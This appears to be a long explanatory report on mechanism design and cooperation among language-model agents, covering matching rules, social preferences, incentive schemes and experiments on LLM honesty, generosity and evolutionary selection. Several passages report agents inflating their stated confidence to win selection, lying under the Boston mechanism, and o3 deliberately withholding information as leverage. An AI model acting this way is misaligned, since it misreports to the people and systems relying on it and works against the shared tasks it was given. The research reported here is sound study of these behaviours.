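School places are another case where payments usually can't be used. Under deferred acceptance, students apply to schools in order of preference. Each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority and rejects the others, who apply to their next choice. The rule is strategyproof for students. Its result is also stable, meaning that no student and school would both prefer each other to their assigned matches.

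Suppose three schools, X, Y and Z, have one place each. Ann prefers Y to X, Ben and Cal prefer X to Y, and all three students rank Z last. X gives priority to Ann, then Cal, then Ben. Y gives priority to Ben, then Ann, then Cal.

1. Ann applies to Y, and Ben and Cal apply to X, which rejects Ben.
2. Ben applies to Y and displaces Ann.
3. Ann applies to X and displaces Cal, who ends up at Z after Y rejects him.

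Ann is now at X and Ben at Y, and both would like to swap. Cal would be no worse off, but he has priority over Ben at X, so the swap would make the result unstable.

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) cites an estimate that about 5 per cent of students in New York City's school match could have had a school they ranked higher. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth (2009) analysed the match and proved that no strategyproof rule can make some students better off than under deferred acceptance while never making others worse off.

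New York's 5 per cent comes from requiring both strategyproofness and stability, not strategyproofness alone. Top trading cycles, a rule that lets students trade their priorities, is strategyproof and efficient for students, but it isn't stable.

### What goodwill can recover

The buyer and seller lose gains from trade because each shades its offer to get a better price. Suppose each values a point for the other at *w* times a point for itself, as in the running prisoner's dilemma, and both know this. In the corresponding equilibrium of the halfway-price rule, they trade whenever the value exceeds the cost by at least

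*t* = (1 − *w*)/(4 + 2*w*)

| Weight on the other's payoff, *w* | Smallest gap that leads to trade | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 84% |
| 0.25 | 0.17 | 93% |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 97% |
| 1 | 0 | 100% |

A moderate goodwill weight of one half recovers about four fifths of the loss here, but mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma requires a weight of two thirds.

A designer can also build rules around agents' social preferences. Daske and March (2024), in *Efficient incentives with social preferences*, prove that with three or more agents, there is a rule that always chooses the outcome with the highest total payoff, keeps all the money in the group and gives everyone a reason to take part. The rule meets the Bayesian standard, but the result requires that each agent's regard for the others be private information.

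The method combines two sets of payments. One makes agents reveal what they want from the decision itself, regardless of how they feel about each other. The other rewards them for revealing those feelings. In the paper's example, each of two agents is equally likely to be selfish or altruistic, and an altruist values a dollar for the other agent as much as 50 cents for itself. If both report that they are selfish, each pays a dollar. If both report that they are altruistic, each receives a dollar. If only one reports that it is altruistic, it pays the other two dollars.

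A selfish agent expects to gain 50 cents by reporting honestly. An altruist expects to lose 50 cents but expects the other agent to gain $1.50, which the altruist values at 75 cents, so it also prefers to take part. A third agent can cover the surpluses and deficits, which average zero, in return for a small fee. The designer can scale up these payments until everyone is willing to take part in the main decision as well. The scheme fails with only two agents, because one's gain is the other's loss and each cares more about its own money.

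The theorem also covers spiteful agents, so it relies on differences in how agents feel about one another rather than on goodwill. Daske and March note that an outsider could use the same kind of scheme to extract money from the group. The operator of an altruistic agent loses 50 cents on average, and so may prefer to deploy a selfish one.

Felix Bierbrauer and Nick Netzer (2016) studied agents whose goodwill depends on whether others have treated them kindly. As Daske and March summarise the result, efficient and voluntary rules exist for such agents only if everyone knows that all of them are conditionally prosocial. Such rules are therefore of little use on a platform open to strangers, where some agents might be selfish.

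### When altruism worsens congestion

Goodwill can also keep agents in a bad arrangement. Suppose agent 1 uses queue A although its data is stored at queue B, and agent 2 does the reverse. Each spends 1.5 minutes transferring data, plus one minute for every job in its queue, including its own. Each job therefore takes 2.5 minutes, for a total of 5.

If agent 1 switches to queue B, its own time falls to 2 minutes, but agent 2's rises to 3.5. A self-interested agent switches anyway. Agent 2 then does best to switch to queue A, after which each job takes one minute, for a total of 2. But an agent that values a minute of the other's time at more than half a minute of its own won't switch first, because that would save it half a minute and add a full minute to the other's time. Two such agents can therefore remain at a total of 5 minutes unless they agree to switch together.

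Ioannis Caragiannis and colleagues (2010) proved limits on the efficiency loss in congestion games where delays grow in proportion to use. With selfish players, the total delay in equilibrium is at most 2.5 times the minimum. If players care about everyone's delay as much as their own, the worst case rises to 3 times the minimum. In a simpler kind of game, where identical players each choose one queue from the same set, altruism lowers the worst case from 4/3 of the minimum to the minimum.

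These figures are for the worst equilibrium, not the typical one, and considerate agents that could talk might easily arrange the switch.

### Rewards that cost nothing

The taxes in the upgrade example and the subsidy in the trading example are a problem because money is scarce. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) points out that rewards for AI agents may cost nothing and have no upper limit. Someone who trains an agent can raise its reward just by changing a number.

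They show that with such rewards, a designer can get agents to carry out any plan they are capable of, provided that different types of agent have different beliefs about the others. Suppose an agent with an urgent job thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that its neighbour's job is urgent too, while an agent without one puts the chance at 40 per cent. The designer can treat each agent's report about its own job as a prediction about its neighbour, and score it as

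*S* = 1 − (*r* − *y*)²

Here *r* is the predicted probability, and *y* is 1 if the neighbour reports an urgent job and 0 otherwise. An agent that falsely claims an urgent job lowers its expected score by (0.8 − 0.4)², or 0.16. If the lie would gain the agent machine time worth 8 points, the designer can deter it by multiplying the score by more than 50. Further rewards can then cancel out any private reason the agent has to depart from the designer's plan.

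If the two beliefs were 41 and 40 per cent, the multiplier would have to exceed 80,000. A multiplier that large is no obstacle if the reward is a number in a training program, but it would be absurd with real money. The engineer doesn't train the four firms' agents, so she can't set their rewards. She can offer them only machine time or money, and both are scarce.

Bergemann and colleagues' result gives good reason to think that a developer that trains all the agents in a system could avoid much of the efficiency loss, but it offers little help to a platform open to unfamiliar agents. Even the developer can't be sure that a trained agent wants what its training rewarded. The paper assumes that the designer doesn't know the agents' preferences, and rewards, like fines, work only on agents that care about them. Bergemann and colleagues present the result as a benchmark and would like rules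 that depend less on the details of what agents believe about one another.

In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a system that selected the two of six language-model agents that reported the most confidence in their contributions. When the agents stood to gain from selection, their stated confidence rose by 0.218 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 95.8 per cent of those that could cross the selection cutoff by exaggerating did so.

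Scoring the agents for accuracy reduced the exaggeration but didn't stop it. Overstating confidence by *d* lowers an agent's payoff by *d*² times the weight of the score, so an agent just below the cutoff loses almost nothing by crossing it. Zhou and colleagues therefore also deducted the benefit of selection and charged a pivotal tax. When the agents had a tool that calculated their payoffs, the share crossing the cutoff fell from 75.3 per cent with accuracy scores alone to 0.8 per cent. A simpler version without the tax reduced it to 2.1 per cent and produced the correct selection more often.

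The guarantee covers only benefits that the platform controls and can deduct. If a firm earns money whenever the system selects its agent, the firm keeps that gain, and near the cutoff even a small gain can make exaggeration worthwhile.

### Whether language models report honestly

A strategyproof rule works as intended only if agents recognise that honesty is safe. Hoshino and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in markets with five applicants and five places, where every agent knew everyone's preferences. In the settings closest to an earlier experiment with people, the models reported honestly 95 per cent of the time under deferred acceptance, compared with about 55 per cent for people. The models were honest 99 to 100 per cent of the time when agents took turns choosing in a random order.

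The models were less reliable under top trading cycles, even though it is also strategyproof. Gemini's honesty rate was usually only 70 to 90 per cent. Hoshino and colleagues suggest that the agents may have misunderstood the rule or reasoned about it too elaborately. An agent gains nothing by lying under this rule, so the lies are evidence of confusion rather than selfishness.

Simple explanations can prevent some of these mistakes. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) tested four older models, including GPT-4o. Under deferred acceptance, the models put 4.2 per cent of pairs of schools in the wrong order on average. The share fell to 0.2 per cent when the instructions explained that a rejection only redirects an application and doesn't harm later ones. Asking the models to plan ahead or think about their opponents made them perform worse overall.

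Newer models bid almost exactly their true value in second-price auctions, but wording could still mislead them. When Zhu and colleagues described the winner's payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids, Claude Sonnet 5 went from bidding its exact value to missing it by an average of $8.70, with values of up to $49. It had often worked out the best bid for an auction in which winners pay what they bid instead. GPT-5 wasn't affected.

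*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) claims that pivotal taxes and similar schemes fail for language models because an agent's valuations depend on its prompt. That seems too strong, because if the prompt fixes the agent's valuations before it reports them, the usual argument for honest reporting still applies. The problem is real if the prompt changes between the report and the outcome, or if it gives the agent preferences that its operator doesn't share.

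Honesty under these rules also isn't evidence of goodwill, since a self-interested agent would be honest too. Hoshino and colleagues' agents often lied under the Boston mechanism, an older school-choice rule that makes acceptances final at every step and so penalises students who list a popular school first and are rejected. Many of the agents that lied got a better place by doing so. Under a more efficient variant of deferred acceptance that isn't fully strategyproof, the models were honest 87 per cent of the time, compared with about 70 per cent for people. But the models lied more often than under the standard version, whereas people lied less. A designer who gives up some strategyproofness for efficiency, and relies on participants not to notice that lying can help them, therefore takes a greater risk with language models than the human experiments suggest.

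## Whether language-model agents are prosocial, and whether this fades with capability

To detect goodwill, researchers have to offer an agent a choice in which it must give something up to cooperate, without telling it which option to prefer. This rules out honest reporting under a strategyproof rule, where the agent can't gain by lying, and CoopEval, which told models to maximise their own points.

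### Early findings of generosity

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, told models they were in a study, explained the rules of a game and asked for a choice. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player either keeps 100 points or gives them to a partner, who receives double. GPT-4o (released in May 2024) gave its points away in 95 of 100 trials. In a second game, it contributed to a common fund in 96 of 100 trials. When it could share 100 points with a partner who had no choice to make, it almost always gave away half.

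These choices required less goodwill than the running prisoner's dilemma example, where mutual cooperation needs a λ of 2. An agent that gives away 100 points loses those 100 and raises the pair's total by 100, so a λ of 1 is enough. In the common fund, four players share double what they put in, so an agent that contributes 100 points loses a net 50 and raises the group's total by 100. This requires a λ of 0.5.

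Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were about as cooperative as GPT-4o in both games, but DeepSeek-V3 cooperated in only 3 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas. How much GPT-4o cooperated also depended on the test. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) had models play repeated games against scripted partners that either always cooperated or always defected. An agent that copied its partner would have cooperated about half the time. In the versions without a moral context, GPT-4o cooperated only 20.1 per cent of the time, although nobody had told it to pursue its own payoff.

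### Estimating λ from behaviour

Huang and colleagues estimated λ for the five models in their experiments. They used the ordinary prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts, without a contract and without the selfish or prosocial prompt. Their method assumes that an agent cooperates with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−β*d*))

Here *d* is how much more the agent values cooperating than defecting, given its λ and how often its partner cooperates. The other number, β, measures how consistently the agent chooses the option it values more. If β is 0, the agent is equally likely to choose either option. The partner is a copy of the same model, so the same λ and β apply to both. Huang and colleagues scaled the payoffs in each game so that the largest was 1, then searched for the λ and β that best matched each model's choices across 30 scenarios.

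| Model | Estimated λ | 95% interval for λ | Estimated β |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.10 | 3.28 to at least 10 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.11 | 0 to 0.36 | 4.26 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.00 | 0 to 0 | 2.30 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.00 | 0 to 0.05 | 7.19 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.00 | 0 to 0.20 | 9.63 |

Four of the five models fall far short of the running game's threshold of 2. GPT-5.4 Mini's choices would fit a negative λ even better, meaning it would give up some of its own payoff to reduce the total, but the method doesn't allow negative values.

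GPT-4o's λ is well above 2, but its low β makes it an unreliable cooperator. In the running prisoner's dilemma, its estimates imply that it would cooperate about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for Gemma. A low β also makes λ hard to measure, because the agent's own payoff then has little influence on its choices and mainly the product of β and λ matters. A λ of 4 with one β fits the data about as well as a λ of 10 with a smaller β. Huang and colleagues therefore treat GPT-4o's estimated λ of 4.10 as a lower bound.

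The prompt may have pushed the other estimates down. It cast each model as an adviser to a user in a high-stakes situation and listed the payoffs to encourage rational play. A model that recommends defection in that role might be serving its user's interests rather than showing indifference to everyone else. The distinction matters little to the engineer with the shared cluster, since the agents in her queue also act for somebody, but it means that a λ near zero isn't necessarily a fixed trait of the model.

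### Newer models in a repeated game

De Melo, Feng and colleagues (October 2026) reported on two generations of models in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*. The older models were Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. The newer ones were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, which are reasoning models, meaning they can work through a problem at length before answering.

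Each model played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against a scripted partner. Each player got 5 points if both cooperated and 3 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 7 and the other player got 2. One script was generous, rewarding cooperation and often forgiving defection. The other was extortionate, often exploiting the model and cooperating just enough to keep it cooperating. The models also saw a description of the partner's reputation and, after each round, a picture of its facial expression.

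Average cooperation didn't fall from the older models to the newer ones. It ranged from 42.9 per cent for GPT-4o to 56.8 per cent for Claude 3.5 among the older models, and from 52.3 to 56.7 per cent among the newer ones. The newer models responded more strongly to how their partner behaved. They cooperated 91.2 per cent of the time with generous partners, compared with 74.4 per cent in the first study, and 17.7 per cent of the time with extortionate ones.

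A selfish agent may also cooperate while there are more rounds to come, so the last round is a better test of goodwill. In that round, defecting on a cooperator earns an agent 2 more points but lowers the pair's total by 1, so cooperation again requires a λ of 2. With generous partners, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated in the last round and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation, but if the reputation was bad, its choice depended partly on the partner's expression. Claude played like an agent with a λ above 2, though an agent that just copied a cooperative partner would play the same way.

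De Melo and colleagues also tested the models on a harmony game, in which cooperation earns an agent more whatever its partner does, so selfish and prosocial agents should both always cooperate. The newer models always did, but the older ones cooperated only about 60 per cent of the time. Some of the older models' choices in the prisoner's dilemma may therefore also have been mistakes, which makes them poor evidence of either kindness or selfishness.

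The study doesn't show what caused the differences between the generations. As de Melo and colleagues acknowledge, the newer models differ in their training data, size, and training for safety and human approval. They also had to explain every decision, while the older models did so only in a separate set of runs. The study doesn't include any model released since mid-2026.

### The evidence that reasoning reduces cooperation

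Li and Shirado compared four models with reasoning counterparts from the same companies. For Claude, the counterpart was the same model with extended thinking turned on. In the table, the first number in each cell is without reasoning and the second is with it.

| Models compared | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, % | Contributions to the common fund, % | Average share given to a passive partner, % |
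|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95, 16 | 96, 20 | 50, 42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 96, 3 | 100, 2 | 47, 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 3, 0 | 23, 0 | 49, 28 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 100, 96 | 99, 93 | 41, 32 |

Every comparison goes in the same direction, but the declines in the first two games range from 3 points to 98. The phrase "spontaneous giving and calculated greed" comes from a 2012 study of people. Those who decided faster contributed more, although other researchers dispute the explanation. Li and Shirado suggest that models become generous because people reward considerate answers during training. They speculate that the later selfishness comes from reasoning techniques first developed for competitive games such as poker.

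Li and Shirado also had groups of four play the common-fund game for ten rounds. Groups of only GPT-4o gained an average of 3,932 points, compared with 740 for groups of only o1. In mixed groups, o1 earned more by taking advantage of GPT-4o's contributions, and GPT-4o gradually contributed less.

Reasoning had less consistent effects on punishment. In the ultimatum game, one player offers to share 100 points, and both get nothing if the other refuses. The lowest offer GPT-4o would accept averaged 10 points and o1's averaged about 7, while DeepSeek's rose from 10 without reasoning to 22 with it. An agent that refuses 10 points loses those 10, and the pair loses 100, so selfish and prosocial agents should both accept. A low minimum therefore isn't evidence of selfishness as λ measures it. The game tests whether an agent will give up points to punish unfairness, and a platform that relies on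 its users to police one another needs some agents that will do so.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* tested whether models would enforce cooperation in a longer game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. Each round, every agent first joined either a group whose members could reward and punish each other or one whose members couldn't. It then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to its group's fund, which grew by 60 per cent before the members shared it equally. In the group that allowed rewards and punishments, an agent could then spend one token to give another member one token or to take away three.

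If all seven agents join the same group, contributing a token costs the contributor 0.77 tokens and raises the group's total by 0.6. An agent that expects no reward or punishment therefore needs a λ of about 1.3 to contribute. The four ordinary models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, close to the 18.3 people contributed in an earlier experiment with the same design. The reasoning models contributed less, from 5.4 for o1-mini to 12.6 for o3-mini on its highest setting. o1-mini contributed 5 tokens or fewer in 69 per cent of its decisions, while the ordinary models never contributed so little.

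The ordinary models also relied much more on rewards than people had. People punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave, while the ordinary models punished at most once for every two rewards. The GPT-4o agents hardly punished anyone.

MoralSim, a test by Backmann and colleagues, adds a moral reason to cooperate in prisoner's dilemmas and common-fund games. Cooperating means reporting earnings truthfully to a business partner, protecting users' privacy or making a safer cleaning product. In some runs, the game ended early if the agent's payoff fell too low. All nine models cooperated more often with a moral context than without one.

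| Model | Reasoning used | Cooperation without moral context, % | Cooperation with moral context, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 32.8 | 76.3 |
| GPT-4o | No | 20.1 | 68.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No | 34.0 | 55.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 19.9 | 48.7 |
| o3-mini | Yes | 20.1 | 46.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | 17.8 | 30.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 5.6 | 22.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 0.7 | 15.3 |
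| Qwen3-235B | Yes | 0.0 | 7.9 |

The two least cooperative models both used reasoning, but o3-mini, which also uses it, cooperated more than two models that didn't. With a moral context, DeepSeek's models with and without reasoning differed by about 7 points, while the six models without reasoning differed from one another by more than 50 points.

MoralSim also measures concern for third parties or for rules, which is different from regard for one's partner. In its privacy scenario, a company that misuses personal data while its rival behaves well wins three quarters of the customers. The companies' combined profit doesn't change, so only concern for the users or for the rule itself would stop an agent from misusing the data, even if its λ is very high.

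### When helping costs nothing

In all these games, an agent can gain something by refusing to cooperate. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) removed that incentive. Ten copies of a model spent 20 rounds completing tasks, each of which required four pieces of information that other agents might hold. Agents could request information, send it and submit finished tasks for free, and they kept a copy of any information they sent. The instructions told everyone to cooperate and maximise the group's revenue, so the experiment tests goodwill that was prompted rather than inherited from training.

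A simple program completed 204 tasks by requesting everything it needed, answering every request and submitting tasks immediately. OpenAI's o3 completed 17 per cent as many, and o3-mini, the weaker model, 50 per cent.

Agents might score low because they refused to help, or because they forgot to ask or didn't submit their work. Yadav and colleagues separated these explanations by automating one side of the exchange at a time. When software made every necessary request, the agents only had to answer, so a low score suggested unwillingness. When software answered every request, the agents only had to ask and submit, so a low score suggested incompetence. The table gives each model's output as a percentage of the simple program's.

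| Model | No automation | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 71 | 76 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |

GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash did badly even when they received every answer they asked for, so incompetence explains much of their poor performance. The three OpenAI models at the top of the table did very well once they no longer had to help anyone. Their written thoughts also suggest that they withheld information on purpose. o3 wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage in 39.3 per cent of its thoughts, and called one piece "a great bargaining chip". Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro never wrote about doing either.

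The gap between o3 and o3-mini is therefore poor evidence that the more capable model was less willing to help. With requests automated, o3 scored 15 per cent and o3-mini 17 per cent. The automated test doesn't measure willingness alone either. In the original version, o3-mini answered 94.6 per cent of the requests it received. If it had kept doing so, automating requests should have raised its score, but the score fell from 50 to 17 per cent. The automation must have changed how it responded, perhaps because so many requests arrived at once.

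Some of the withholding may have come from misunderstanding the task. The game had no market, yet o3 and GPT-5-mini treated information as something to trade. When Yadav and colleagues added instructions to request the information they needed, send what others asked for and submit promptly, GPT-5-mini's output doubled and o3's rose by 83 per cent, though o3 still reached only about 31 per cent of the simple program's output. A small bonus for sharing also helped both models.

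Across the eight models, the correlation between general capability and tasks completed was 0.16, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Yadav and colleagues conclude that capability doesn't predict cooperation. But with only eight models, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the data are compatible with a fairly strong relationship in either direction. The number of tasks completed also depends on competence, not just willingness to cooperate. The result doesn't support the claim that prosociality fades with capability, but it doesn't rule it out either.

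### Why newer models might cooperate less

At least four explanations fit the low cooperation of many newer models. Reasoning before answering may lead a model to recognise that defecting earns a higher payoff. Newer training may have changed models' dispositions, whether or not they reason first. Newer models may understand the rules better and so no longer cooperate by mistake. Or they may recognise a standard problem from game theory and give the textbook answer, even if they would behave differently in a real task.

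Most of the comparisons change several of these things at once. When OpenAI went from GPT-4o to o1, for example, it changed both the training and the amount of reasoning. A few experiments kept the model the same:

- Turning on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extended thinking reduced its cooperation by 4 points in Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma and by 6 in their common-fund game.
- Requiring GPT-4o to write out 15 steps of reasoning reduced its contributions to the common fund from 96 to 33 per cent. But GPT-4o had itself broken the problem into steps, and in one trial the last step was to "ensure self-interest", so the extra reasoning may have carried a selfish instruction with it.
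- Raising o3-mini's reasoning effort from low to medium to high in *Corrupted by Reasoning* increased its average contribution from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens. The last figure comes from a single run, in which contributions varied widely.
- Presenting the same game to o1-mini as a community project reduced the share of decisions in which it contributed 5 tokens or fewer from 69 to 46 per cent, again in a single run.

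The Claude comparison best isolates the effect of reasoning, and that effect was small. The o3-mini results point the other way. DeepSeek-V3 was uncooperative in the prisoner's dilemma even without extended reasoning. The evidence that reasoning itself makes models selfish is therefore much weaker than the contrast between GPT-4o and o1 suggests.

Given the results of the harmony game, misunderstanding could explain some of the older models' behaviour. When de Melo and colleagues reduced how much the newer models could reason, those models still did better at that game than the older ones, so the improvement probably comes partly from training.

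There is also some evidence that models fall back on textbook answers. In its written reasons, o1-mini mentioned Nash equilibrium strategies for 36 per cent of its contribution decisions, compared with 4 per cent for the cooperative models. These reasons may not reflect how the model decided, but its behaviour was odd for an agent weighing costs and benefits. When the fund grew by 150 per cent instead of 60, the agent lost less by contributing and the group gained more, yet o1-mini's average contribution fell from 5.4 tokens to 1.4. This result also comes from a single run, so it could be chance.

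### An experiment that could separate the causes

De Melo and colleagues propose varying only how much a fixed version of a model can reason. That would isolate the effect of reasoning, but testing the other explanations requires three more variations. Researchers could run the same test on versions saved at different stages of training. They could present the same payoffs either as an abstract game or as ordinary work, such as sharing a computing cluster. And they could tell half the agents which choice earns them more and which earns the group more, so that misunderstanding no longer affects the result.

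| Main cause | Expected result |
|---|---|
| More reasoning | Cooperation falls as the same version reasons for longer, in both the abstract game and the work setting |
| Newer training | Later versions cooperate less even with reasoning turned off and the payoffs explained |
| Better understanding | Explaining the payoffs makes earlier versions cooperate as little as later ones |
| Textbook answers | Cooperation is low in the abstract game but not in the work setting |

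The work setting should be a single encounter with a stranger and should avoid moral language, because MoralSim's stories changed the reasons for cooperating as well as the wording. Researchers could have the agent act for a user in half the trials and for nobody in the other half, to find out how much of the apparent selfishness is loyalty to the user. They could then estimate λ for each condition by varying how much defection benefits the agent and harms the group.

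## Whether competition and selection remove prosocial agents

The four firms can replace their agents whenever they like, and each will probably keep whichever finishes its jobs soonest. Tests of today's models therefore don't show which agents will be using the cluster in two years. If considerate agents lose time by holding back, the firms may drop them one by one, even if nobody wants a less cooperative cluster. A queue full of considerate agents also attracts outsiders who want to exploit it.

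### The argument from natural selection

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, even if some developers succeed in building altruistic ones. His reasons are that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition between companies and between countries weakens their safety measures, and that natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour.

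He bases the first premise on three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. The cluster could easily meet all three. The firms' agents differ, a firm usually builds its next agent from the model or prompt it already has, and firms copy what works for their rivals. The agents don't need to reproduce themselves or want to spread.

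Hendrycks supports the second premise by comparing an agent that never breaks the law with one that only avoids getting caught breaking it. The second agent can do everything the first can, and it can also break the law when that is safe and profitable. The comparison assumes that restraint doesn't attract business. If customers can recognise the stricter agent and prefer it, its operator may earn more.

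By "selfish" Hendrycks means behaviour that helps an agent's own traits spread at others' expense, whatever the agent is trying to do. That isn't the same as a λ of zero, and an agent might spread precisely because it treats its users well. He also worries mainly about people rather than other agents. He thinks AIs could well develop reciprocity among themselves because they would have something to offer one another, but that people would eventually have little to offer them. Someone could accept his argument and still expect the agents in the engineer's queue to cooperate.

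Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, observe that both sides of this debate have argued largely in the abstract. Maarten Boudry titled his reply to one warning about evolving AI *Domesticated, not feral*. Farmers decide which animals breed, and developers and operators can likewise select agents for traits other than profit. The argument that selection removes prosocial agents is therefore strongest where operators select only for earnings.

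### A population that starts 90 per cent cooperative

Replicator dynamics is a simple model of what happens when operators copy whatever earns more. If *x* is the share of cooperators, their share in the next generation is

*x*′ = *x* × *f*<sub>C</sub> / *f*

*f*<sub>C</sub> is the cooperators' average payoff, and *f* is the whole population's. In the running example of a prisoner's dilemma with random pairs, an agent that always cooperates earns 3*x* on average, and one that always defects earns 5*x* + (1 − *x*) = 1 + 4*x*.

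| Generation | Cooperators, % | Cooperator's payoff | Defector's payoff | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0 | 2.70 | 4.60 | 2.89 |
| 1 | 84.1 | 2.52 | 4.36 | 2.82 |
| 2 | 75.3 | 2.26 | 4.01 | 2.69 |
| 3 | 63.2 | 1.90 | 3.53 | 2.50 |
| 4 | 48.0 | 1.44 | 2.92 | 2.21 |
| 5 | 31.3 | 0.94 | 2.25 | 1.84 |
| 6 | 16.0 | 0.48 | 1.64 | 1.45 |

Two generations later, fewer than 1 per cent of the agents cooperate. Defectors earn more than cooperators in every generation, but by the end they earn far less than the cooperators did at the start.

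This result is a more reliable guide to the direction of change than to its speed. If every agent also earned 20 points a generation from work that involved no dilemma, the first step would reduce the cooperators' share only from 90 to 89.3 per cent. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) models 512 users who copy more successful assistants and prompts. It likewise aims to identify where such a population tends to settle, not how long a real one would take.

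Luck also matters in small populations. According to *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), when the stakes are tiny and copying is partly random, selection is so weak that cooperative and uncooperative rules coexist. Unconditional defectors gain a stronger advantage as the stakes rise. However, the five language models in the same paper behaved less like unconditional defectors at higher stakes. These findings are compatible because the first is about which agents get copied and the second is about how a fixed agent behaves. Good behavior by agents when a lot is at stake therefore doesn't show that their operators will keep them.

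### When cooperators mostly meet one another

Random pairing is the worst case for cooperators. In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2012) measure how far pairing is from random with an index of assortativity, σ. It is roughly how much more likely an agent is to meet a given type if it is that type itself. The index is 0 when pairs are random and 1 when each type meets only its own.

If σ is one half and 90 per cent of agents cooperate, cooperators meet other cooperators 95 per cent of the time, while defectors meet cooperators only 45 per cent of the time. Cooperators earn 2.85 points on average and defectors 2.80, so the cooperators' share grows.

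Alger and Weibull ask which preferences can withstand a small number of newcomers with different ones. Their answer is an agent that maximises

*U* = (1 − κ)*u*(*a*, *b*) + κ*u*(*a*, *a*)

where *a* is the agent's own action, *b* is its partner's, and *u* is the agent's own payoff. The first part is ordinary self-interest. The second is what the agent would get if its partner acted as it does, so κ measures how much weight it puts on doing what would be best if everyone did the same. Their main result is that the stable κ equals σ. With random pairing it is zero, and pure self-interest survives. In the running game, an agent of this kind cooperates with a cooperator once κ reaches one half.

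Such an agent follows a moral rule and needn't care about its partner, so it isn't prosocial in the sense of having a positive λ. But *Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists* gives a counterexample to the main result and a way to repair that result. It also shows that if agents can choose their actions at random, any stable preference leads to the same behaviour as a form of ordinary altruism. The two accounts differ on which kind of goodwill survives, but in both it is crucial how often agents meet others of their own type.

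AI agents could often meet their own kind, for example if many firms in one industry use the same provider's agent. They could also choose their partners. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) models this choice and finds that a preference for partners of one's own type can survive if it is combined with efficient play. It also finds that when agents can't see one another's preferences, survival requires stronger favouritism towards their own type. A newcomer whose agent was considerate but unfamiliar would then have trouble finding partners.

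### When agents can see what others want

When agents are paired at random and don't know one another's preferences, evolution favours self-interest. Alger and Weibull credit this result to two earlier papers, including *Evolution of Preferences* by Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya (2007). When agents do know one another's preferences, evolution usually favours preferences other than self-interest, because others respond to an agent's preferences as well as its actions.

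Cooperative agents can succeed even if they only occasionally recognize each other. Suppose everyone defects and earns 1 point. A new type of agent cooperates only when it recognizes that its partner is the same type, and each agent has a one-in-ten chance of recognizing this. The new type also earns 1 point against the defectors, but when two of the new agents meet, they earn an average of 1.29 points each, so their type can spread.

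Dekel and colleagues found that a rare but fully revealing signal can upset a strict Nash equilibrium, such as mutual defection in the running game, in which each player would lose by switching alone. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, calls this result surprising and shows that if the signal is almost uninformative, every strict Nash equilibrium remains stable, however often agents receive it. This suggests that reliable checks on a few agents may protect considerate ones better than a vague reputation score for all of them. The benefit disappears if selfish agents can fake the results of these checks, which is the verification problem discussed earlier.

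### When an operator gains from an agent with different goals

An operator may earn more from an agent whose goals differ from its own. Fershtman and Judd studied this in 1987 with company owners and their managers, in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*. When firms compete by choosing how much to produce, each owner gains by rewarding its manager for more than profit alone, because the manager then competes more aggressively.

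Suppose two firms make the same product at a cost of 1 point per unit, and the price is 13 minus the number of units they produce together. Two managers who maximise profit will make 4 units each and earn 16 points each. If one owner rewards its manager for sales as well as profit, that manager might make 6 units. The other manager's best response is to make only 3, so the first firm earns 18 points and the second earns 9. But if both owners choose the most profitable reward for sales, they create a social dilemma in which each firm makes 4.8 units and earns only about 11.5 points.

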